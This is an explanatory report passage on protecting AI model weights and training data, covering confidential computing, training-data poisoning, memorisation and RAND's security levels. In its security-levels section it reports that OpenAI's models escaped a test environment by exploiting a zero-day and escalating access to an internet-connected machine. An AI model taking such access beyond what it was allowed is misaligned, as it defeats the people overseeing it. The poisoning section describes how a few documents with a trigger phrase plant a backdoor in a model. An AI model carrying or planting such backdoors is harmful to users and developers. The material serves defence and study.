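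Monitoring is another difficulty, because hardware that hides a program from the cloud provider also hides it from some of the developer's own tools. NVIDIA, for example, disables detailed performance tracing in confidential mode because the traces could reveal protected data. A developer has to decide in advance how its staff would investigate an incident inside a machine they can't inspect.

### Attackers with physical access

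Accounts differ on how confidential computing protects the weights once they reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in GPU memory. Yin and Wang, as well as Jain and colleagues, say the GPU stores them there unencrypted and only controls which programs may access them. The speed tests support the second account, since encrypting every read from memory would probably slow the calculations noticeably.

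Access controls protect the weights from other software, but Jain and colleagues warn that an attacker who probes the hardware could still recover them. In 2025, academic researchers showed that a device attached to a server's memory connections can expose secret keys in processors with confidential computing, even though their memory is encrypted. These include the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the developer's key service would then release the key that decrypts the weights.

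These attacks require access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not the data centre's own staff or a government that can compel them to help. Confidential computing therefore protects the weights well against an administrator who snoops through software, but much less well against an operator willing to tamper with its own machines. Developers that build their own data centres avoid depending on another operator but have to guard the buildings themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical security goals for data centres to its roadmap for this reason.

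### CloakLM

CloakLM, a research prototype from the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes data copied from GPU memory hard to reassemble into a model. Serving software normally places weights in continuous stretches of memory in a predictable order, so an attacker who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in 2-megabyte blocks. It also sends meaningless traffic between the processor and the GPU, which slows down anyone copying data over that connection.

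Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker is outside the serving system but may have probed the hardware, taken over a neighbouring computer or gained control of another GPU on the same internal network. They also assume that the serving machine's operating system, drivers and hypervisor (the software that divides a computer into virtual machines) can be trusted. An attacker who controls any of these could read the list of where each block went and reassemble the model. CloakLM therefore doesn't replace confidential computing, which is meant to protect the weights from a hostile hypervisor.

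The team tested CloakLM on models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from copied memory, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes when CloakLM was used. CloakLM also raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short. The team also simulated an attack that records traffic between the processor and GPU. The attack normally produced a perfect copy of a small image classifier, but with CloakLM the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

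CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 36 seconds to that of the largest, and scattering the blocks took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. This is much less overhead than confidential computing usually adds, but the protection is also weaker, because all the weights are still in memory in readable form, only out of order. The developer's 140-gigabyte model would fill 70,000 blocks, far too many for an attacker to try every order. But an attacker might be able to use statistical patterns in the numbers to work out which blocks belong together. The tests used attacks that rely on continuous memory, not attacks designed to defeat CloakLM. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and accept that determined attackers may eventually find a way around it.

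### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the secure weight module (SWM). It would store the weights and perform all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant unit. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth among their priorities for AI security and ranked confidential computing fourth.

An SWM would resemble a hardware security module, but it would have to contain the equivalent of a full GPU. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers for an attacker to exploit, and would accept only the few commands needed to run a model. The developer could write the weights once into one section of its memory. Fixed connections would let the calculations use the weights but would prevent any command from copying them to the section that holds questions and answers. If somebody tried to open the unit, it would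 detect the intrusion and erase its secrets.

Even a perfect enclosure would leak some information, because every answer a model gives reveals a little about its weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail of the answers, adding small random changes to them and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades showing that hardware security modules can perform their operations without revealing the keys, but no comparable research exists for AI models.

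The SWM does not exist yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect a complete module to be several years from production. They suggest it should slow a model by less than 10%, but no one has tested this target on a prototype.

A module that can only run models would also be of little use to researchers such as Mika, who needed to record the model's internal numbers, and the developer couldn't use it to train the next version. The developer would therefore have to keep at least one other copy of the weights on ordinary GPUs, and a thief would probably target that copy instead.

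## Keeping training data confidential and unaltered

A training dataset is usually much larger than the model it produces. A common rule of thumb is that a developer needs about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. At that ratio, the example developer's 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 terabytes, which is 40 times the size of its weights.

The dataset's size protects it less than a weight file's size does, because a thief needs nearly all of a weight file to get a working model, while even a small part of a dataset can be worth stealing. At an egress limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying the whole dataset would take 65 days. If it includes 200,000 customer conversations of 5 kilobytes each, copying those would take 17 minutes.

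More people and companies also handle the data, which may come from websites, publishers, customers and paid writers. The Annex A controls on intellectual property (A.5.32) and personal information (A.5.34) require the developer to identify and meet the legal duties that come with some of this data.

### From collection to deletion

Suppose the developer wants to train its model on the 200,000 conversations so that it answers customers better. The table shows the six stages the conversations go through.

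| Stage | What the developer does | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Checks that it may use the conversations for training; records their source, owner and tier | A.5.9 (inventory), A.5.12 (classification), A.5.34 (privacy) |
| Labelling | Has an outside company rate the answers in 5,000 masked conversations | A.8.11 (masking), A.5.20 (supplier agreements), A.6.6 (confidentiality agreements) |
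| Cleaning | Removes duplicates, errors and unsuitable text | A.8.32 (change management) |
| Training | Lets the training program read the data and blocks exports | A.8.3 (access restriction), A.8.12 (leakage prevention) |
| Archiving | Keeps the exact version it used, with a tested backup | A.8.13 (backup) |
| Deletion | Deletes every copy it no longer needs | A.8.10 (deletion) |

Masking means hiding sensitive details before other people or programs see the data. With pseudonymisation, the developer replaces each name with an alias and stores the list matching aliases to names separately. Anyone who has the list can restore the names. Anonymisation is irreversible, but ISO warns that other details can still identify a person indirectly. For example, a conversation without names may mention that the customer is the only vet on a small island.

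Replacing phone numbers with their hashes is a weak way to anonymise them because it is easy to undo. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds. ISO therefore advises adding a salt, a random value that changes the hash. For inputs as short as phone numbers, the developer also has to keep the salt secret.

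Labellers have to read the conversations, but the developer can limit how much each person sees. If 50 labellers share the work and two of them rate each conversation, each labeller sees 200 conversations, or 0.1% of the full dataset. The labelling software should show conversations one at a time and offer no way to download the rest.

To prevent leaks, ISO suggests tools that let people work on remote data but not copy it elsewhere. The owner of the data should approve any export. Such tools can't stop a labeller from photographing the screen, so ISO relies on terms of use, training and audits for that. It also suggests replacing authentic information with false information to confuse spies. A developer that tried this with training data would have to keep the false data out of its own training runs.

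When the developer no longer needs the conversations, it has to find and delete every copy. These may include an original export, masked and cleaned versions, a tokenised version for the training program, a backup and the labelling company's copy. ISO recommends recording each deletion because the record helps investigators if the data leak later. ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 2* notes that the standard requires no written policy for deletion or leakage prevention, although it recommends having one.

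A developer may need to archive the exact data it used to train a model so that it can find out why the model misbehaves, but a licence or a privacy law may require it to delete that data. The developer can keep hashes of the deleted files to show which version of the data it used, but the hashes would not let anyone examine the text.

### Keeping customers' data apart

Suppose a bank and an insurer each pay the developer to adapt its model to their internal documents. The developer can store the two sets separately, with different keys and access lists. But if it then trains one shared model on both sets, the insurer's staff may see text from the bank's documents in the model's output.

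A safer approach is to train a separate adapter for each customer and load it only for that customer's users. The developer gives up some quality, since each adapter learns from only one customer's documents. The developer also has to keep shared caches and logs from mixing different customers' questions and answers.

### Confidential data in the weights

Deleting a conversation from every disk does not remove it from a model that has already learned from it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model has memorised a training text if it assigns that text an unusually high probability. Extraction, a narrower concept, means getting the model to reproduce the text in its answers.

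Models can also correctly guess text they have never seen, so a test of memorisation should compare training text with similar text the model was not trained on. Cooper and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, with the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of comparable passages it had not trained on. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

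The rate for private conversations could be quite different. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. Wikipedia passages appear on many websites, whereas a customer's conversation may appear only once. Removing duplicates during cleaning should therefore help confidentiality as well as quality. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. If each conversation counted as one sequence, that would be 200 to 20,000 conversations. This range is too wide to be very useful, so the developer should test its own model, holding back a few thousand conversations from training for comparison.

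Failing to extract a text doesn't show that the model hasn't learned it. The probability of a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 38%, the probability of the whole passage is only about 10⁻²¹. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues found that probabilities above thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ were evidence of memorisation, because comparable unseen text had lower probabilities. At 10⁻²¹, someone making a billion attempts per second would need about 30,000 years on average to obtain the passage.

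If someone with the weights has a document and suspects that the developer trained on it, they can directly calculate the probability the model assigns to it, without waiting for the model to output the passage. Stolen weights can therefore reveal more about the training data than ordinary queries do.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, recommends generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. By the same reasoning, weights trained on confidential data should be in at least the same tier as the data. The developer's final weights are already critical, so they stay in that tier. But an adapter trained on the customer conversations should move from moderate to high, even though it doesn't work without the main model.

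A public chatbot can't treat every answer as confidential, so the developer has to decide before training which data its users may see. The same question arises before it publishes weights, since it can't recall them if someone later extracts a customer's address. It can leave the conversations out, mask them thoroughly or use differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. In its simplest form, the method guarantees that:

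P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

With ε = 1, including a conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which NSA notes can reduce accuracy.

Test questions can leak through training as well. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word. The developer should therefore search its training data for copies of its hidden test set.

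### Detecting changes with hashes and signatures

To detect tampering, the developer hashes each file on receipt and again before training. The example below uses two files from the licensed corpus, with invented hashes shortened to their first four characters.

| File | Contents on arrival | Hash on arrival | Hash before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | Ordinary articles | 9f2c | 51be | Program stops the training run |
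| 418 | Articles that include a malicious document | d07a | d07a | Program accepts the file |

A hash or signature verifies data only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand and seven other countries. For example, if someone alters a training file in storage, its hash will no longer match. But if the file already contained a malicious document when the publisher delivered it, the hash will still match as long as nobody has changed the file since.

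How much a hash helps therefore depends on when the attacker acts. Some large image datasets are lists of links to other people's websites. When a site's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images. The NSA says this can cost as little as $60 for one dataset and is often possible for about $1,000. If the people who compiled the list recorded a hash of each image, anyone who downloads the dataset can detect replaced images and discard them.

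Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. It publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a page is copied, leaving volunteers no time to remove it. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Checking the published copy against its hash would not detect the false text, because the hash is computed after the text is inserted. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying pages in random order or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them.

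A developer that collects text directly from the web often has no trusted original to compare it with. NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. An attacker then has to poison more sites, but the developer also discards accurate information that appears only once.

Cleaning creates another difficulty, because it changes files legitimately and gives them new hashes. The developer needs to know who made each change and why. NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person sign their own revisions, and recording the data's history, or provenance, in a ledger to which people can only add entries. One way to build such a ledger is to link the entries:

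entry hash = Hash(previous entry hash, dataset hash, description of change, signer)

If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. An administrator who controlled the whole ledger could recalculate every later hash, so the developer should regularly save the latest hash outside the ledger. The NSA recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

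A signature shows whose key signed a change but can't show that the change was sensible or honest, so a second person should review what each revision to an important dataset adds and removes before approving it. If a revision alters millions of documents, the reviewer can't read them all and would instead examine the cleaning program, summary figures and a sample. Control A.8.32 requires procedures for changes to information systems and facilities, and the developer can apply the same procedures to datasets.

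### How few documents can poison a model

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. To poison 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to insert about 155,000 documents of average length. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that far fewer documents could be enough.

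Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model write nonsense when a prompt contained the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

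The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Larger models were about as easy to poison as smaller ones, even though they were trained on much more clean data.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds to users. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. An attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, although Souly and colleagues say there is less research on how practical this is. The example developer's cap of 200 conversations per labeller also limits how much one dishonest person can alter, and comparing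 the two ratings of each conversation may expose the changes.

Random checks are unlikely to find so few documents. At the same average length, the developer's 1.4 trillion tokens would make up about 833 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned and reviewers read a million at random, they would have only about a 26% chance of seeing one, and they would also have to recognise it as poisoned.

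The study doesn't establish that 250 documents would compromise a model of that size or today's largest models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The backdoor behaviours tested were simple, and more complex ones might require more documents. A filter that removes nonsense text would probably have caught the documents in the main experiment, but it would not catch well-written poisoned documents.

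Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Second Key Update*, part of the International AI Safety Report, that poisoning could require far fewer resources than building or maintaining robust defences. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a method. This helps little unless the developer has kept the data and knows where they came from.

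### The 2025 guidance and its 2026 follow-up

*AI Data Security* came out in May 2025, five months before the poisoning study. The NSA wrote this advisory guidance with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. Its ten practices cover provenance, integrity checks, digital signatures, trusted infrastructure, data classification and access control, encryption, certified storage, privacy techniques, deletion and repeated risk assessment. Most have a counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001, but the advice on signed revisions and provenance ledgers is more specific than the controls in Annex A.

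The guidance then covers three sources of risk: the data supply chain, malicious changes and data drift. Drift occurs when the data a system receives gradually diverge from its training data, which lowers its accuracy. NSA suggests that slow changes in performance probably indicate drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. This rule is reasonable for crude sabotage but not for a backdoor, which causes no visible change until someone uses its trigger.

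NSA's proposal to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples looks weaker after the October study, in which extra clean data mixed in with the poison had little effect. Training on clean data after the poisoning did weaken one backdoor, so when the clean data is added may matter.

The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring data suppliers to certify that their data are free from known compromised material. Such a certificate covers only the compromised material that the supplier has discovered. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data properly should not use them until better trust infrastructure exists. A small developer would find this advice hard to follow, since it would lose much of the text that language models usually learn from. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe precise filtering methods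 and call filtering a "best-effort endeavor".

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published a broader guide to AI supply chains in October 2025, and agencies from seven other countries joined the expanded edition of March 2026. The guide still refers readers to the May 2025 guidance for general data security. NCSC-NZ says that attackers are already poisoning training data, though its case study names no affected organisation.

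The new edition adds a quarantine for external data, according to a list of changes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). The example developer could receive each delivery in an isolated storage account, scan it automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move it to the training systems only after it passes. This would protect the developer's other systems from harmful files even if the scan missed some poisoned text.

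NCSC-NZ also suggests training several models on different datasets, or different parts of one dataset, and investigating any differences in their results. This would be very expensive for a large model, but the developer could train small models with and without a suspicious delivery of data. If the model trained with the delivery performs worse or gives strange answers, the developer can reject the delivery. The comparison would still miss a backdoor unless a test question happened to contain its trigger.

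## Security levels matched to the attacker

An asset ranking shows how much harm a theft would do, but not which attackers the protection must stop. The example developer's final weights are critical whether the likely thief is a hobbyist guessing passwords or a foreign intelligence service, but a defence that stops the hobbyist may not slow the intelligence service.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale that people usually use to specify the attacker when they discuss the security of model weights. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. It covers only the theft of weights that a developer wants to keep secret, so a company could reach a high level and still be vulnerable to poisoned training data.

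### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attacks into five classes by the money, people, expertise, infrastructure and existing access behind them. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence service can appear in two. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year (class 4) but give only a handful top priority (class 5).

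The researchers then listed 38 ways to steal weights. Earlier sections covered some of these, such as using a leaked password, finding a poorly protected extra copy or bribing an employee. Others include getting a spy hired at the company, picking up electromagnetic signals from its equipment and breaking in with weapons. Most of the 38 have been used in real attacks, though not necessarily against AI companies.

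For each class of attacker, the experts scored how feasible each method was from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against a typical technology company with only basic protection. RAND combined their answers into a rough consensus rather than averaging them.

These scores helped determine the level at which each defence first appears. If a method scores 1 for the three weaker classes and 3 for standard state operations, the defence against it belongs in SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the two state classes. A company whose security team has dealt only with criminals may never have prepared for these eight methods.

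| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Least privilege; multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorisation; software that makes weights hard to copy; an insider threat programme |
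| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in standard operations | Hardware limits on outbound data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a capable attacker may already know a way through some of them. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% for two layers, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. These figures assume the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls all eight, an attacker can get through all of them by taking over that account.

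### Why a level is not a guarantee

Each level has a definition and a benchmark. A system meets the definition if it will probably stop most operations of a certain class. The benchmark lists the measures that the experts considered the minimum for achieving that result. A company could implement the whole list and still lose its weights, or achieve the result in another way. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

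Even a system that meets the definition can fail if enough attackers try. If it stops 90% of operations and ten attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The definition of SL5 is worded more cautiously than the others, requiring only that one "could plausibly" claim that the system stops most top-priority operations.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it reduces the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unrealistic. Some thought limits on outbound data were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they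 were ineffective and very disruptive.

A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. The example developer limits outbound traffic and uses confidential computing, both of which are SL4 measures. But while three laptops held compressed copies of its model, it did not even meet the SL2 benchmark, which allows weights only on servers. In practice, a model is only as secure as its least protected copy:

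effective level = lowest level among all the places that hold a copy

The benchmarks can also become outdated as attackers gain new abilities. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and AI models can now do some of the work that used to require rare experts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* describes how the company's models got out of a test environment in July 2026. They found and exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and then gained further access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection. If criminals can use models this capable, they may be able to use some methods that RAND considered feasible only for states, and defences against those methods would then belong in SL3.

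### The SL5 Standard

RAND's benchmark for SL5 is a list of short phrases such as "extreme isolation of weight storage", which is too vague for a company that has to design a building or order chips. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is developing more detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1), in March 2026. They describe the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's scale, the draft also covers integrity and availability.

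The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance. For example, control PE-2(3) restricts who may enter a facility without an escort, and lets the organisation choose what authorisation is required. The draft specifies the highest of five staff clearance levels, and adds that two authorised people must be present at all times.

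The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families. A full standard would need many more, but the Task Force began with measures that take years to prepare. Buildings have to meet the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms containing secret material, so they can't have windows unless safety codes require them. Chip manufacturers have to design security features into AI chips before production begins. Companies also need time to vet staff, and the draft leaves open whether they can do this well enough without government help. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* supports starting early, because security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and some can't be added later.

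The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It doesn't expect them to work at that level now.

#### One control in full

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the removal of information from a system, and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. For model weights, the overlay specifies that programs that read the weights run only in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connections, and that hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

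Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters, which a thief could compress to 500 gigabytes, and wants a theft to take at least a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the limit is:

500 gigabytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 16 kilobytes per second

At four bytes per token, this is enough for about 4,000 tokens per second. The developer can use this capacity more efficiently by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. The overlay suggests, for example, removing the model's reasoning from its answers. If the model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of the final answer, doing so lets the enclave deliver ten times as many answers.

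Staff have to use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the connection. The developer also monitors traffic for unusual patterns and hidden data, but the cap is meant to work even if the monitoring fails. To test the control, the developer could ask a team of attackers to get a dummy file of the same size out of the enclave. The overlay doesn't specify how often to run this test.

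For the example developer's 70-billion-parameter model, which compresses to 35 gigabytes, the same one-year target would allow only about 1.1 kilobytes, or 280 tokens, per second. That is about two tokens per second for each of the 125 research and engineering staff. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the control works only when the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and they require alternative controls in other cases. They haven't set a numerical limit. They also warn that the cap may make training one model across several distant data centres infeasible, because the sites would have to exchange too much data.

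### How the scale differs from ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 also requires, in control A.8.12, measures to prevent data leakage from systems that handle sensitive information. It doesn't specify an attacker, a maximum transfer rate or a minimum time for a theft. As with the other Annex A controls, the organisation decides how strong the measures should be.

An organisation can therefore be certified and still be at SL1, with defences that might stop only amateurs. If a developer sets its risk acceptance limit high enough, it can leave the risk of weight theft untreated, have the risk owner approve the decision and still conform to the standard.

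RAND also contrasts its scale with general frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which increasingly let organisations define their own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable when an organisation is mainly protecting its own economic interests, but a problem when a breach would harm society broadly. With fixed levels, however, a company may concentrate on meeting the listed requirements and neglect risks specific to its own systems.

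The scale also doesn't determine which level a particular model needs. A developer can decide this through its ISMS, for example by requiring SL3 for every asset in the critical tier and having the risk owner formally accept the remaining risk from state attackers. If it published this policy, customers would know what it meant by "highly secure". SL3 may become easier to apply, since NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for it and on the SL5 overlay at a July workshop on AI data centre security.

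### The public record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day and a second, more debatable case, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These findings are compatible because both companies had already given the weights to selected outsiders, and neither leak appears to have involved a break-in.

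In the main incidents reported in 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messages, and OpenAI's models accessed datasets at Hugging Face. Neither these incidents nor the distillation campaigns that eSecurity Planet reported in September involved the model weight files.

In a November 2026 incident, an attacker replaced model weights instead of stealing them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that somebody swapped an openly available model on the servers of Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, for a version that refused almost nothing. Customers used the altered model for more than two days. When Prime Intellect later ran two capability tests on it, the scores were unchanged, so such tests would not have revealed the swap. Comparing the file's hash with a trusted value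 could have revealed it.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Theft by copying is easy to miss, and a company that discovers it may prefer not to announce it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But spies may have had little need to steal weights so far, because distillation is cheaper and published models are often only months behind.

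States and insiders have stolen comparable secrets. The published talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole many of the plans and designs for the US F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 chip design documents, even though many people regard Google as a leader in security.

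Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. This personal estimate is now 18 months old. If it was right, most of these companies could not yet reliably stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee, let alone a state.

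### Whether SL5 is possible

In 2024, RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI companies are at least several years away from even a minimal version of SL5. One reason is that researchers use a lot of software from small outside developers, any of whom an attacker might compromise. A company could write its own replacements, but these might contain more weaknesses for a state to exploit than the popular tools they replaced, because fewer people would use them and discover their flaws.

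AI companies may also find it hard to adopt the methods that governments use to protect secrets. Thiergart points out that many technical staff at US AI companies are not US citizens and that government security clearances take too long. Dividing staff into strict compartments would slow research too much, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage accepts that protecting everything would be too difficult but thinks companies can protect weights. Unlike a research idea, which fits in a sentence, the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and almost nobody who uses the model needs to read the file. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people depend on these keys but never need direct access to them, so the keys' owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison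 is imperfect because a key fits inside a hardware security module, while a large model runs on many machines at once.

RAND is more optimistic in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) than in its earlier report. It concludes that companies or governments could already build SL5 facilities for running finished models with proven technology. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

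SL5 therefore now looks feasible for running a finished model for a limited group of users, though nobody has yet shown this in a working facility. Its feasibility is much less certain for research and training, where people constantly change the software and bring in new data. A developer that ran its model in an SL5 facility but kept another copy on an SL3 training cluster would still be at SL3 overall until it deleted that copy or raised the cluster to SL5.

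### Whether SL5 is worth the cost

Brundage estimates that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. A company that slowed its research by half to improve security would soon fall behind, so it can't reasonably adopt every measure on its own.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that strict security would also hinder safety research, perhaps more than other research. Much safety research consists of experiments on the most capable models, which fewer people could then use. Researchers who study a model's internal workings might be unable to export their results, because the data could reveal too much about the weights. The post still considers this a small sacrifice for a company whose technology could cause extreme harm.

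In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five levels, proposes developing the necessary tools and facilities now without using them everywhere. Nevo argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI development. The US government would first fund small facilities that only run models, and then full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doubts that companies will pay for enough security themselves, since others would bear most of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily puts itself at a disadvantage. The proposal only postpones the loss of speed, because once a model is dangerous enough to need SL5, its developer will still have to accept slower work, possibly when competition is most intense.

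Thiergart argues that security remains important even if competitors will build a similar model within a year. Theft may become less attractive, but close competition gives rivals a stronger reason to sabotage each other's models. The most distinctive protection in the SL5 draft, a cap on outbound data, does little against sabotage because training requires large amounts of incoming data, and an attacker can hide harmful material in it. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen this data, but says that current screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

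Lower levels are useful even if SL5 proves unattainable. A developer at SL3 may still lose its model to a top intelligence service, but it will probably keep the model from most criminals and terrorists. A state that steals the model also has reason to keep its copy from terrorists.

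## What standards and laws require for model weights

No law requires a developer to reach one of RAND's security levels. Most texts on AI security are advisory, and a developer has to follow them only if it has promised a customer or regulator that it will. The few binding laws apply only to the largest models and describe the required protection in a phrase or two. The EU lists measures in much more detail in a voluntary code, which it accepts as evidence of compliance with its law.

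### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 27001 binds only organisations that claim to conform to it or have agreed to do so in a contract. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor ISO/IEC 27002 mentions model weights. A developer that includes weights in the scope of its ISMS treats them like any other information and decides how precisely to describe them. Its asset register might list each checkpoint separately or have a single row for "research storage".

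ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies and processes for developing or using AI responsibly. Its reference controls cover matters such as the effects of AI on people, the origin of data and the recording of events, but none mentions model weights. The accompanying guidance mentions data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) as threats to consider. A developer that follows only this standard has to assess the risks of its AI systems but gets no instructions for storing weights.

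ISO/IEC 27090 directly addresses attacks on AI systems, including poisoning and model theft. It became a draft international standard in 2025. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a developer can use it to choose controls for its ISMS but can't be certified against it.

### Catalogues and guidelines for AI security

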